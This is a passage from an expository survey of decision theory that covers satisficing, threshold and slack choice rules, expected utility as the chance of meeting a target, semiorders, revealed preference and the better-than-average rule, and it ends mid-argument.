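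If the menu contains a gamble that is certain to reach θ, Simon's rule accepts the same options as the chance-of-success and capped-payoff rules. This is because only a gamble that is certain to reach θ has the highest possible chance of success, 1, or the highest possible capped payoff, θ. The expected-payoff threshold can still accept risky gambles such as G.

A blog post about AI systems, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, defines a satisficer by the expected-payoff threshold. Its example is an agent that makes paperclips and is content once the expected number reaches 9. One commenter notes that this agent would be content with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ probability of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. An agent that caps the payoff at 9 would value the same gamble at almost nothing. The commenter writes the difference as min(E[X], 9) versus E[min(X, 9)], where E is the expected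 value. The first caps the average, while the second caps each payoff before averaging.

Performance targets often encourage people to maximise their chance of meeting them. A manager who receives a bonus for reaching 10 will choose K from our three gambles, but an employer who wants the highest expected payoff would choose G. Abbas and Matheson observe in *Utility* that managers with fixed targets often make choices that do not maximise their employer's expected utility.

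### Which of these rules maximise expected utility

An expected-utility maximiser has a function v on payoffs and chooses a gamble with the highest expected value of v(X), where X is the gamble's payoff. The chance-of-success rule does this with v(r) = 1 if r ≥ θ and 0 otherwise, because the expected value of v(X) is then the probability that X ≥ θ. The capped-payoff rule does it with v(r) = min(r, θ). When payoffs are certain, the two rules lead to different choices only if no option reaches θ. With gambles, they can also disagree when some options have a good chance of reaching it.

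An agent that maximises its chance of success and an agent with capped payoffs differ in their attitudes to risk. Suppose each can choose between a gamble that pays either 8 or 11 and the gamble's expected payoff for certain. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected payoff is 9.5, which is below the threshold, so the first agent prefers the gamble. If 11 has a probability of 0.9, the expected payoff is 10.7, which meets the threshold, so the first agent prefers the certain amount. The agent with capped payoffs prefers the certain amount in both cases.

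*Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) defines several attitudes to success and failure by reversals of this kind, and shows that they are compatible with standard expected utility theory. The axioms of that theory, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, require the agent to rank all gambles completely and transitively. The ranking must also meet a continuity condition on probabilities and satisfy the independence axiom, explained below. The axioms do not require v to be continuous or to have any particular shape, so v may jump at a threshold or become flat above it. Separately from these axioms, Alaoui and Penta assume that the agent always prefers more money to less, which rules out the flat parts.

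People may of course care about both the amount and whether they succeed. In the model of Diecidue and Van De Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, the agent adds the chances of success and failure to an ordinary expected utility. This is equivalent to expected utility with a jump at the threshold. For example, if w is an ordinary utility function and success is worth a bonus of k, then

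E[w(X)] + k·Pr(X ≥ θ) = E[v(X)],

where v(r) is w(r) + k for payoffs of at least θ and w(r) for lower payoffs. Researchers often place the jump at zero, between losing money and gaining it. Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven, in *No aspiration to win*, looked for a jump there in two experiments and found no support for one, which leaves open whether people have thresholds at other levels.

The expected-payoff threshold, by contrast, violates the independence axiom. This axiom requires an agent that is indifferent between two gambles to remain indifferent when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Suppose θ is 10 and the agent can have either 10 or 100 for certain. Both are acceptable, so the agent is indifferent between them. Now mix each evenly with a payoff of 0, so that a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the original payoff or nothing. The expected payoffs are 5 and 50,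 and only the second is acceptable.

No function v on payoffs can represent these choices. The first choice requires v(10) = v(100). The second requires

½v(10) + ½v(0) < ½v(100) + ½v(0),

which implies v(10) < v(100). The other two rules avoid the contradiction. By either standard, the payoffs of 10 and 100 are equally good before the mixture and equally good after it.

The violation arises because, under an expected-payoff threshold, a surplus in one outcome can make up for a shortfall in another. The extra 90 units make no difference when the payoff is certain, since 10 is already enough, but they matter when the agent might get nothing. So the agent cares whether the prize is 10 or 100 before the coin toss, but not after it has won.

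An agent that takes the highest expected payoff when no gamble reaches θ still maximises min(E[X], θ). This function gives a value to each gamble as a whole, so it can represent the agent's choices from every menu of gambles, but it is not the expected value of any function of the payoffs. In the discussion under the blog post, one reader suggests a utility of 9 whenever the expected number of paperclips is at least 9, and the post's author classes the result as a maximiser with a bounded utility function without making this distinction. The agent maximises a bounded utility function over gambles, but it does not maximise expected utility over numbers of paperclips.

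An observer can nevertheless recover a utility function over payoffs from such an agent. Bouyssou and Marchant suppose that a person judges each option only as attractive or unattractive. The payoff depends on which of at least three states of the world occurs. In their model, an option that pays aᵢ in state i is attractive exactly when

p₁u(a₁) + p₂u(a₂) + … + pₙu(aₙ) > 0,

where pᵢ is the person's probability for state i. They prove that, under certain conditions, the judgements determine the probabilities uniquely and determine u up to multiplication by a positive constant.

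The borderline cases make this possible. Suppose an investment's return depends on whether the summer is wet, dry or average, and the investment is just on the borderline. We raise its return in a wet summer from 5 to 8 and find that we must cut its return in a dry summer from 4 to 2 to bring it back to the borderline. The gain and the loss in expected utility must cancel out, so

p(wet)·[u(8) − u(5)] = p(dry)·[u(4) − u(2)].

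With enough comparisons of this kind, the observer can work out the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utility differences. The function u is a utility function relative to a threshold rule, in the sense of the previous section. The person does not maximise the expected value of u, and may find an option attractive even if another attractive option gives a better outcome in every state.

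### Utility as the chance of meeting a target

Maximising the chance of reaching a known threshold is a special case of maximising expected utility. Conversely, *Expected Utility Without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1996) shows that, for a very wide class of utility functions, an agent maximising expected utility chooses as if it were maximising its chance of reaching a random threshold.

Let U be a bounded, increasing utility function on a range of payoffs with a lowest and a highest value. "Increasing" here allows flat stretches, and if U jumps at some payoff, it takes the higher value there. Since changing the unit and zero point of utility does not affect an expected-utility maximiser's choices, we can scale U so that it runs from 0 to 1. It then has all the properties of a distribution function, which gives the probability that a random number is at most x. We can therefore define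 a random target V by

Pr(V ≤ x) = U(x),

and make V independent of every gamble on the menu. A certain payoff of x meets the target with probability U(x). For a gamble X with finitely many payoffs, we average over them:

Pr(X ≥ V) = Σ Pr(X = x)·Pr(V ≤ x) = Σ Pr(X = x)·U(x) = E[U(X)].

The first step assumes that the gamble's payoff and the target are independent, so learning the payoff gives no information about the target. The gamble's expected utility is therefore the probability that it pays at least as much as the target.

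The three gambles from before show how this works. The table gives each gamble's chance of meeting the target under different assumptions about V.

| Target V | Equivalent rule | G | H | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for certain | Chance of success | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 | Capped payoff | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30 | Maximise expected payoff | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.27 |

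The capped-payoff agent likes H because a payoff of 9, though it always misses a target of 10, meets nine tenths of the targets between 0 and 10. Even an agent that maximises its expected payoff behaves as if it had a target that could lie anywhere in the range of possible payoffs.

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the result to Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which the probabilities are the agent's own. They argue that uncertain targets are common in business. A government contractor often has an exact specification to meet, but a firm that sells to the public has to guess what its customers will require. They also note that the usual way of measuring utility already produces a probability. An analyst finds the chance of getting the best outcome, rather than the worst, that would be as good as getting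 a payoff x for certain, and uses that chance as the utility of x.

The theorem gives another explanation of risk aversion. An expected-utility maximiser is risk-averse when each additional unit of money adds less utility than the one before. In terms of targets, this means that low targets are more likely than high ones, so the first units of money do the most to improve the chance of success. If the most likely target is the agent's present wealth, and targets become less likely in both directions, the agent avoids risk over gains and seeks it over losses, a pattern psychologists have often reported. LiCalzi (1998), in *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty*, argues that the target account explains why utility functions have these shapes, while the utility account only describes them. But the explanation needs independent evidence about people's targets, because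 we can construct a target distribution to match any bounded increasing utility function.

### What the equivalence says about how agents decide

LiCalzi describes maximising expected utility and maximising the chance of meeting a target as two different procedures that lead to the same choices. Any argument that it is rational to choose as an expected-utility maximiser would therefore supports both procedures equally, and so does any experiment in which people choose that way. Bordley and LiCalzi conclude that "there is no way to tell" which procedure an agent is following. This is true if we observe only the agent's choices among gambles that are independent of the target.

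The proof constructs V from U, just as the classical result constructs a utility function from choices, so we cannot infer that the agent has a target in mind. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that V might represent what the agent could get by declining all the gambles, the agent's uncertainty about the right threshold, or what someone in the agent's position could fairly expect to win. They find none of these interpretations completely convincing, though they think them more illuminating than the usual accounts of utility. Abbas and Matheson use the same mathematics but do not treat utility as a belief about a target. They keep the agent's beliefs about what will happen separate from its preferences over the results.

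The theorem also does not make every maximiser a satisficer in Simon's sense. An agent that maximises its chance of meeting a target still has to compare all the gambles, and needs probabilities for both the payoffs and the target. Bordley and LiCalzi explicitly keep optimisation as the guide to rational choice. An agent that accepts any gamble with at least a 90% chance of success would be closer to Simon's satisficer, but it violates independence. It accepts both a gamble with a 90% chance of success and one with a 100% chance. If we replace each with a 95% chance of playing that gamble and a 5% chance of failure, the chances of success fall to 85.5% and 95%, and the agent accepts only the second.

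The equivalence also requires the target to be independent of the gambles. Suppose an investor wants a return that at least keeps up with inflation, and inflation is equally likely to be 2% or 8%. One fund returns 5% when inflation is high and nothing when it is low, so it always falls short. Another returns 5% when inflation is low and nothing when it is high, so it succeeds half the time. Both funds have an even chance of returning 5% or nothing, so every utility function on these returns gives them the same expected utility, but the investor prefers the second fund.

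Bordley and LiCalzi show that we can sometimes remove a target's dependence on the options by describing the payoffs differently. If an investor's target is the inflation rate, subtracting inflation from each return makes the target a fixed return of zero, and the investor is an expected-utility maximiser again. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2006) show that the standard form of expected utility, in which the value of a payoff does not depend on the state of the world, corresponds to a target independent of the options.

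Other evidence could help distinguish the two procedures. If a firm's apparent utility function reflects uncertainty about what its customers require, the firm should stop valuing small improvements that still fall short once it learns the exact requirement. Bordley and LiCalzi draw a similar conclusion about future choices. People are usually less certain of the income they will need in ten years than of the income they need today. If their utility function reflects this uncertainty, an analyst should not assume that today's function will also describe their later choices.

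## Accepting options close to the best: thresholds that depend on the menu

A fixed threshold does not depend on the other options on the menu. Many agents instead accept an option because it is not much worse than the best one available. A shopper may ignore a price difference of a few cents, or be unable to taste the difference between two coffees. The simplest such rule is constant slack, under which the agent accepts x when max u − u(x) ≤ ε. If ε is 1 and the options yield 10, 9.2 and 8.4, the agent accepts the first two and rejects the third.

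| Menu | Accepted options |
|---|---|
| {10, 9.2} | Both |
| {9.2, 8.4} | Both |
| {10, 8.4} | 10 |
| {10, 9.2, 8.4} | 10 and 9.2 |

Judging by its choices from pairs, the agent is indifferent between 10 and 9.2 and between 9.2 and 8.4, but prefers 10 to 8.4, so its indifference is not transitive. Van Rooij (2011), in *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior*, quotes an example by Duncan Luce. A coffee drinker may be indifferent between 100 and 101 grains of sugar, between 101 and 102, and so on up to 5,000, but is probably not indifferent between 100 grains and 5,000.

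The rule satisfies property alpha. Removing options from a menu cannot raise its highest payoff, so an option within ε of the best stays within ε of the best when others are removed. The rule violates property beta, because the agent accepts options worth 9.2 and 8.4 when they are the only two available, but accepts 9.2 and rejects 8.4 when an option worth 10 is added. By the classical result, no utility function has exactly the accepted options as its maximisers.

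### Semiorders

Say that x beats y if u(x) − u(y) > ε. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, set out axioms for relations of this kind, which he called semiorders. In a common modern version, there are three conditions:

- No option beats itself.
- If w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x.
- If w beats x and x beats y, then any further option z either loses to w or beats y.

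A constant slack satisfies all three conditions. For the second, whichever of w and y has the higher payoff beats both x and z. For the third, w beats z if z is no better than x, and z beats y if z is better than x. Conversely, every semiorder on a finite set comes from some payoff function with a constant slack.

Several economists then asked which choice rules a semiorder can generate if the agent accepts every option that nothing else on the menu beats. Jamison and Lau's *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice* (1973) gave necessary and sufficient conditions, and Peter Fishburn gave another characterisation in 1975. One requirement is alpha. Another is that if the agent accepts x from each of several menus, it must accept x from the menu that combines them. A third is that if a menu gains new options and the agent accepts none of them, it must still accept everything it accepted before.

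These conditions are not yet sufficient. Imagine a guest who prefers a good wine to a bad one and a good cheese to a bad one, but cannot compare wine with cheese. The guest's choices meet all three conditions, as Tyson shows for any transitive strict preference. But a semiorder would also require the guest to prefer the good wine to the bad cheese or the good cheese to the bad wine. The guest has neither preference, so we cannot place the four items on a single scale with a constant slack.

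Van Rooij reaches semiorders from satisficing. He defines "better" in terms of "good" rather than "best", and lets what counts as good depend on the menu. From each menu the agent calls some options good and some bad, and it may leave others in between. One option is better than another if, when only those two are available, the agent calls it good and the other bad. He shows that this relation is a semiorder under four conditions:

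- The agent never calls an option both good and bad in the same menu.
- If x falls in a higher category than y in one menu, y never falls in a higher category than x in another.
- If a menu contains a good option and a bad one, so does every larger menu that includes it.
- If x is good and y is bad in some menu, every smaller menu containing both also has a good option and a bad one.

For example, an agent might call the best option good and the worst bad whenever their values differ by more than 1, and otherwise call nothing good or bad. Given options with values 10, 9.2 and 8.4, it calls 10 good and 8.4 bad and leaves 9.2 in between. Without this middle category, the agent would have to call every option either good or bad, and van Rooij's conditions would then produce an ordinary ranking with transitive indifference.

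This agent's preferences form the same semiorder as those of an agent with a slack of 1, but the two may choose differently. If this agent takes only good options when there are any, it takes only 10 from the full menu, while the agent with slack also accepts 9.2. Knowing that an agent's preferences form a semiorder is therefore not enough to predict which options it will accept.

### Preferences that fade in larger menus

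The slack may also vary with the menu. In Tyson's general form, the agent accepts an option x from the menu A when u(x) ≥ θ(A), where θ(A) is the threshold for that menu. Constant slack is the case θ(A) = max u − ε, with the maximum taken over A, and the better-than-average rule sets θ(A) equal to the average payoff in A.

Tyson explains why thresholds might vary. His agent has a ranking of the options but perceives only part of it when the menu is complex. He assumes that adding options never makes a menu simpler, so an agent that perceives x as better than y in one menu still does so when other options are removed. The agent accepts every option in a menu for which it perceives no better alternative there.

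Suppose four options yield 0, 1, 2 and 3. An agent choosing from {1, 2, 3} sees that 3 is best and accepts only 3. When the menu also includes 0, the agent notices only that the other three options are better than 0, so it accepts all three. Its threshold has dropped from 3 to 1. This violates alpha, because the agent accepts 1 from the larger menu but rejects it from the smaller one.

Tyson replaces alpha and beta with two other conditions.

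- **Strong Expansion.** If the agent accepts any member of a menu A from a larger menu B, it also accepts from B everything that it accepts from A.
- **Base Acyclicity.** The agent's choices from pairs never form a cycle, such as taking only x over y, only y over z and only z over x.

Strong Expansion resembles beta, but it also applies when the agent rejects from A the option that it accepts from B. Alpha rules this case out, so Strong Expansion and beta are equivalent under alpha. Tyson proves that, with finitely many options, his two conditions hold exactly when the choices have a threshold form in which, whenever B contains A, θ(B) can exceed θ(A) only if it is above every payoff in A.

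Constant slack violates this restriction. When 10 is added to a menu of 9.2 and 8.4, the threshold rises from 8.2 to 9, so 8.4 is no longer accepted but 9.2 still is. In Tyson's model, an agent that perceives one option as better than another also perceives any third option as worse than the better one or better than the worse one. The agent with constant slack perceives that 10 is better than 8.4 but cannot tell 9.2 apart from either.

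The assumption that larger menus are harder has exceptions, as Tyson acknowledges. A new option can carry information about the old ones, as snails did in Luce and Raiffa's restaurant example, and so reveal a preference the agent had not perceived. Tyson also considers someone who must choose between a firing squad and electrocution. The choice becomes easy if dinner at Buckingham Palace is also available, but this is compatible with his assumption because the person may still be unable to rank the two methods of execution.

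### A slack that grows with the menu

Frick (2016), in *Monotone threshold representations*, combines limited discrimination with the effect of larger menus. Her agent accepts

C(A) = {x ∈ A : max v − v(x) ≤ δ(A)},

where v represents the agent's true ranking and the slack δ(A) never decreases when the menu gains options. An observer sees the agent's choices but neither v nor δ.

An agent's choices can reveal that x is truly better than y in two ways. First, the agent may accept x and reject y from the same menu, written x R y. Since the same slack applies to both options, v(x) must be higher than v(y). Second, the agent may accept some option w from a menu containing y, but reject w once x is added, written x Q y. The slack has not shrunk, so w can have become unacceptable only because x raised the highest value on the menu. Hence x is better than everything that was there before, including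 y.

If Frick's model is correct, following these relations from one option to the next always leads to lower values of v, so they can never lead back to the start. She proves the converse as well. *A choice rule on a finite set fits the model exactly when R and Q together contain no cycle.*

The proof constructs v and δ. Consider an agent with these choices:

| Menu | Accepted options | Slack in the construction |
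|---|---|---|
| {x, y} | x and y | 1 |
| {x, z} | z | 0 |
| {y, z} | z | 0 |
| {x, y, z} | y and z | 2 |

The agent accepts z and rejects y from {y, z}, so z R y. It accepts y and rejects x from the full menu, so y R x. The ranking is therefore z, y, x. In general, the relations may leave some pairs unranked, and we can rank those pairs in any way that creates no cycle.

We then give the options values that double at each step, v(x) = 1, v(y) = 2 and v(z) = 4. A menu with one option has a slack of 0. If the agent accepts anything besides the best option, the slack is the difference in value between the best option and the worst one it accepts. This is 2 − 1 = 1 for {x, y} and 4 − 2 = 2 for the full menu. If the agent accepts only the best option from a larger menu, the slack is the largest slack of any smaller menu inside it, which is 0 for {x, z} and {y, z}.

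Because of the doubling, the gap between any option and the next one down is larger than every gap among the options below it. So a slack that a menu inherits from a smaller menu is too small to admit an option the agent rejects. Frick's full proof also shows that the slack never decreases as menus grow.

She states an equivalent condition, **Occasional Optimality**. From every menu A, the agent accepts at least one option x* with two features. First, if the agent accepts any member of A from a menu containing x*, it also accepts x* from that menu. Second, adding a member of A to a menu containing x* never makes the agent reject something it accepted before. The best option in A has both features, because no member of A can raise the highest value of a menu that already contains that option. For an ordinary maximiser, any accepted option can serve as x*.

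Frick motivates her model with evidence that people choose less accurately from larger menus. In an experiment by Naresh Malhotra that she cites, consumers picked the option closest to their stated ideal with a probability of 0.34 from 15 options and 0.23 from 25. A constant slack could also produce this drop, because a larger menu usually contains more options close to the best, so the agent would choose the best one less often. Violations of alpha would be better evidence that the slack grows, because they cannot occur when it is constant.

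### How the models fit together

Any threshold θ(A) can be written as a slack δ(A) = max v − θ(A), so the models differ only in how the slack may vary from menu to menu.

| Model | Restriction | Choices fit the model exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximisation | No slack | Alpha and beta hold |
| Constant slack | The same slack in every menu | Alpha and Occasional Optimality hold |
| Tyson | A larger menu has a higher threshold only if no old option reaches it | Strong Expansion and Base Acyclicity hold |
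| Frick | The slack never decreases as the menu grows | Occasional Optimality holds |
| Unrestricted threshold | None | R has no cycles |

Frick shows that her model includes the three above it in the table, and the unrestricted model includes hers. Constant slack and Tyson's model have only maximisation in common, because alpha and Strong Expansion together imply maximisation. The agent in the previous example fits Frick's model but not constant slack or Tyson's model. It accepts y from the full menu and rejects it from {y, z}, which violates alpha. It also accepts both x and y from {x, y} but only y when z is added, which violates Strong Expansion.

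Only the unrestricted model covers an agent that accepts both options from every pair but accepts only the best option, z, from {x, y, z}. Adding y to {x, z} makes the agent reject x. Under Frick's model, y must then be better than z, but the agent accepts z and rejects y when all three are available.

### How little an unrestricted threshold implies

Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson (2013), in *Two-stage threshold representations*, credit the result in the last row of the table to Fuad Aleskerov and Bernard Monjardet. The proof is short. If the agent accepts x and rejects y from A, then u(x) ≥ θ(A) > u(y), so a cycle in R would require some payoff to exceed itself. Conversely, if R has no cycles, we can extend it to a ranking u of all the options and let θ(A) be the lowest u among the accepted options. Every accepted option then reaches the threshold, and every rejected option falls below it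 because R ranks the accepted options above the rejected ones.

The model therefore requires only that the agent accept the top part of each menu according to some fixed ranking. The number of options accepted can vary from menu to menu without any pattern. With four options in a given strict order, the agent can accept the top one or two from each of the six pairs, the top one, two or three from each of the four triples, and the top one, two, three or four from the full menu. This gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 different rules. Only eight of them amount to maximising a utility function, one for each choice of which neighbouring options in the order have equal utility.

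The model still excludes the diner who orders the second most expensive wine. This diner takes 30 over 20 from {20, 30, 40} but 20 over 30 from {20, 30}, which is a cycle. An agent that accepts exactly one option from every menu fits the model only if it is a maximiser, because R then ranks the accepted option above everything else on the menu.

To detect slack, an observer needs to know the whole set of acceptable options, which an experimenter can ask for. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports a laboratory study in which 138 subjects could choose several goods from each of 50 menus. Most subjects came close to maximising a utility function, usually with more than three indifferences between different goods.

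Usually, however, an observer sees the agent take only one acceptable option at a time. Tyson (2008), in *Satisficing and Salience*, suggests that the agent takes whichever acceptable option stands out most. He illustrates this with a grid of 36 sums of money. Two cells pay the maximum of $56, but a reader is more likely to notice first a cell with "ten dollars" written in words. His agent maximises salience g(x) among the options with u(x) ≥ θ(A). Advertising can then make a consumer worse off by changing what they buy, without changing how they rank the options.

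Manzini and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions, this two-stage model can explain any pattern of single choices. Give each option a different salience g, let u = −g, and set θ(A) equal to the u of whatever the agent chose from A. Only the chosen option and less salient ones then pass the threshold, so the chosen option is the most salient acceptable one. The claim that someone satisfices and then breaks ties by a second criterion can therefore be tested only if we restrict the threshold or measure u or g independently. Tyson restricts the threshold in the same way as in his earlier model.

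### Recovering the true ranking

An agent that accepts inferior options may still reveal how it ranks all its options. Suppose the payoffs are 10, 9.2 and 8.4, and the slack is 1. The agent never rejects 9.2 when 10 is available. But it accepts 8.4 from {9.2, 8.4} and rejects it once 10 is added, so 10 Q 9.2. It also accepts 9.2 and rejects 8.4 from the full menu, which shows that it ranks 9.2 above 8.4. An observer who assumes Frick's model can therefore recover the complete order, even though the agent cannot tell 10 from 9.2 in a direct comparison.

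Sometimes the order remains incomplete. In an example by Frick, an agent chooses among w, x, y and z. It accepts only w from {w, x}, only z from {y, z}, and w and z from {w, y, z}. From every other menu it accepts everything. These choices reveal that z is better than w and that w is better than both x and y. They do not reveal whether x is better than y, because either ranking fits them.

The inference from Q relies on slack never shrinking as menus grow. If the threshold is unrestricted, only R reveals anything. The choices of the agent with three payoffs then reveal that 10 and 9.2 are each better than 8.4, but not which of the two is better.

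### Thresholds that depend on the option

Some options are harder to judge than others. We can allow for this by giving each option y its own slack δ(y), so that the agent accepts x when

u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y) for every y in the menu.

An option y then beats x when u(y) − δ(y) > u(x). If each option y is represented by the interval from u(y) − δ(y) to u(y), one option beats another when its interval lies entirely above the other's. This relation is called an interval order. It satisfies the first two conditions for a semiorder but not always the third. Events in time can be ordered in the same way, with one event preceding another if it ends before the other begins.

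Suppose three job offers have clear values of 30, 60 and 90, and a start-up's offer has an interval from 20 to 100. The offer of 90 beats the offer of 60, which beats the offer of 30. In a semiorder, the start-up's offer would then have to lose to the offer of 90 or beat the offer of 30. It does neither, because its interval contains all three values, so a constant slack cannot represent these preferences.

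Aguilera and Ülkü (2017), in *On the maximization of menu-dependent interval orders*, let the slack depend on both the option and the menu, provided it never decreases as the menu grows. They give axioms for this model, which includes Frick's model and fixed interval orders as special cases.

### Approximate maximisation in limited data

The results so far require the observer to know every option the agent would accept from every menu. An economist with a shopper's receipts knows only one choice from each of a few menus. Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, asks when such data fit a utility function u with slack that depends on the option.

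Without some further assumption, any observed choices fit the model, because an agent with enough slack accepts everything. Dziewulski therefore lets the observer specify that some options are objectively better than others, meaning that the agent never accepts the worse one when the better one is available. For example, a bundle with noticeably more of every good might be objectively better than one with less.

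Suppose a traveller picks hotel A over hotel B, but on another occasion picks B over A with free breakfast. An exact maximiser who values breakfast cannot make both choices. The first implies that A is at least as good as B, and the second that B is at least as good as A with breakfast, so A would have to be at least as good without breakfast as with it. If A is worth 5, B is worth 6 and A with breakfast is worth 7, an approximate maximiser who accepts any option within 1 of the best can make both choices.

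These choices also reveal that B is better than A, although the traveller chose A over B. Write A⁺ for A with breakfast. The traveller accepted B when A⁺ was available, so u(B) ≥ u(A⁺) − δ(A⁺). The traveller would never accept A when A⁺ was available, so u(A⁺) − δ(A⁺) > u(A). Therefore u(B) > u(A). The traveller's choice of A over B shows only that A is worse than B by at most δ(B).

In general, x is *strictly revealed preferred* to y if the agent chose x when something objectively better than y was available. Dziewulski proves that, under mild technical conditions, the data fit approximate maximisation if and only if this strict relation has no cycles. His journal article, *A revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation* (2025), has the same central condition. Exact maximisation also rules out certain cycles that combine strict and weak comparisons, such as the traveller's,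 as explained in the survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024). If the traveller also chose A over B with breakfast, the strict relation would contain a cycle, and the data would not fit even approximate maximisation.

The strict relation and the objective comparisons together bound the true ranking by identifying, for any option x, some options that must be better and some that must be worse. Dziewulski shows that these bounds cannot be improved, because if the data do not force y to be better than x, some utility function that fits the data ranks x above y. He extends the idea to menus, calling one menu robustly preferable to another if, for every u and δ that fit the data, everything the agent might choose from the first is better than anything the agent might choose from the second. A larger menu need not be robustly preferable to a smaller one it contains, since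 the agent may choose badly from either.

These conclusions depend on what the observer counts as objectively better. If the traveller might overlook the free breakfast, we can no longer infer that B is better than A. Dziewulski cites an experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck in which 90% of subjects said they never wanted to choose a lottery that was plainly worse than another, but 85% of them chose such a lottery at least once. He therefore suggests counting a bundle as better only when the difference is large enough to notice.

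This approach gives a new interpretation of a common measure of irrationality, Afriat's cost-efficiency index. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) explains that if a consumer's index is 0.95, some utility function makes each chosen bundle at least as good as any bundle more than 5% cheaper. Dziewulski shows that the index also measures how well a consumer can tell bundles apart. An index of 0.95 fits a consumer who reliably notices when every good in a bundle increases by a factor slightly above 1/0.95, an increase of about 5.3%. His earlier paper, *Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (2016), proposed a way to measure such thresholds from purchases.

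But consumer data often cannot show whether the cause is poor discrimination or satisficing. Dziewulski proves that the two models fit the same data when every menu that contains an option also contains everything objectively worse than it. Ordinary budgets have this property, because a shopper who can afford a bundle can also afford less of everything in it. With other menus, the models can fit different data. Suppose b is objectively better than a, and d is objectively better than c. An agent that picks a over d and c over b cannot be an approximate maximiser, because a and c would each have to be better than the other. It can still be a satisficer whose threshold varies freely, such as one that ranks the options b, a, d, c from best to worst and accepts both b and c from {b, c}.

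If we assume more about utility, we can measure the slack in money. Suppose a shopper's utility is the value of the goods minus what they cost, and the slack is a constant ε. The shopper buys 3 coffees when they cost $2 each and 5 when they cost $3 each. Let d be the value of the two extra coffees. At $3 each, they cost $6, and the shopper buys them, so d ≥ 6 − ε. At $2 each, they cost $4, and the shopper doesn't buy them, so d ≤ 4 + ε. Both can be true only if ε is at least $1.

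*Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model* (2020) states the general condition, which it credits to Roy Allen and John Rehbeck. If the shopper buys the bundle xᵗ at prices pᵗ on occasion t, then for every sequence of M occasions that returns to its start,

(1/M) Σ pᵗ·(xᵗ − xᵗ⁺¹) ≤ ε,

where t + 1 stands for the next occasion in the sequence. The smallest ε that satisfies all these inequalities is the least slack that can explain the shopper's purchases. For the two coffee purchases, the left-hand side is (3 × 2 − 2 × 2)/2 = 1.

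## The better-than-average rule

An agent with a constant slack compares each option only with the best one on the menu. Under the better-than-average rule, every option affects the comparison. The agent accepts x when

u(x) ≥ Σ π(y)u(y),

where the weights π(y) in the reference distribution sum to 1. They are equal unless stated otherwise, so the right-hand side is the ordinary average.

On a finite menu, the best option always qualifies. If the rule required a payoff strictly above the average, sometimes no option would qualify, as with payoffs of 5, 5 and 5. With equal weights, this happens only when all the payoffs are the same. With unequal weights, it happens whenever all the weight is on options with the highest payoff. For example, someone who judges jobs only against their present one, and already has the best job available, would have to reject that job too.

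The "at least average" version of the rule also works on some infinite menus where no option is best, such as the earlier one with payoffs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Every reference distribution gives an average below 1, and some option exceeds that average. The rule can fail if the average is infinite. With payoffs of 2, 4, 8, … and weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, each option adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite and no payoff reaches it.

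Any acceptable option is at least as good as the average result of drawing an option at random with the weights in π, but the rule guarantees little more. If one option is worth 100, one is worth 2 and 98 are worth nothing, the average under equal weights is 1.02, so the agent may take the option worth 2.

### How each option moves the threshold

With equal weights, we can rewrite the condition for accepting x as

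Σ (u(x) − u(y)) ≥ 0.

The agent accepts x if its total lead over the worse options is at least as large as its total shortfall from the better ones. Among options worth 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0, the option worth 7 leads by 3 and 7, which total 10, and falls short by 3 and 2, which total 5, so the agent accepts it.

If a menu of n options has average payoff m, adding an option with payoff r changes the average to m + (r − m)/(n + 1). The threshold therefore falls if the new option is worse than the average and rises if it is better.

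| Menu | Average | Accepted payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 6 | 10, 9, 7 |
| The same without the 0 | 7.5 | 10, 9 |
| The same with an 18 added | 8 | 18, 10, 9 |
| The same with two more 10s | about 7.1 | 10 (all three), 9 |
| The same with three more 0s | 3.75 | 10, 9, 7, 4 |

The second row violates property alpha. The agent accepts 7 from the full menu but rejects it from the smaller one, although the only option removed is one it would not have taken. The third row violates property beta, because the agent accepted both 9 and 7 before 18 was added, and of those two it now accepts only 9.

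The last two rows show how someone else could exploit the rule. A booking site that lists an excellent hotel under three names can make the agent turn down a good hotel it would otherwise have accepted. A letting agent can get a client to accept a mediocre flat by showing a few hopeless ones first. Neither trick works on a maximiser or on an agent with a constant slack, because copies and hopeless options don't change the highest payoff.

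The rule satisfies one of the three conditions that choices based on a semiorder must meet. If a menu gains new options and the agent rejects all of them, it still accepts everything it accepted before, because options below the new average must have lowered the average. The rule violates the other two conditions. One is alpha, and the other says that an option accepted from each of several menus must be accepted from the combined menu. Suppose two different options each pay 10. The agent accepts 5 from a menu of 10, 5 and 0, whichever of the two it contains. The combined menu contains both 10s but only one 0, so the average rises to 6.25 and the agent rejects 5.

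### Its place among threshold rules

With θ(A) equal to the average payoff in A, the better-than-average rule fits the unrestricted threshold model but none of the narrower ones. The rule violates both alpha and beta. Constant slack requires alpha, and Tyson's model requires Strong Expansion, which fails whenever beta fails. In Frick's model, the slack may vary but never decreases as the menu grows. Measured in the agent's own payoffs, the slack is the highest payoff minus the average, which is 5 for the menu {10, 5, 0} and 4 for {10, 9, 5, 0}, so it shrinks when 9 is added. This alone does not rule out Frick's model, because v can take any values that fit the agent's choices, and the slack might grow on some other scale.

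In fact, *no choice of v and δ works*. Suppose that v and a slack δ that never decreases represent the rule, and consider three menus:

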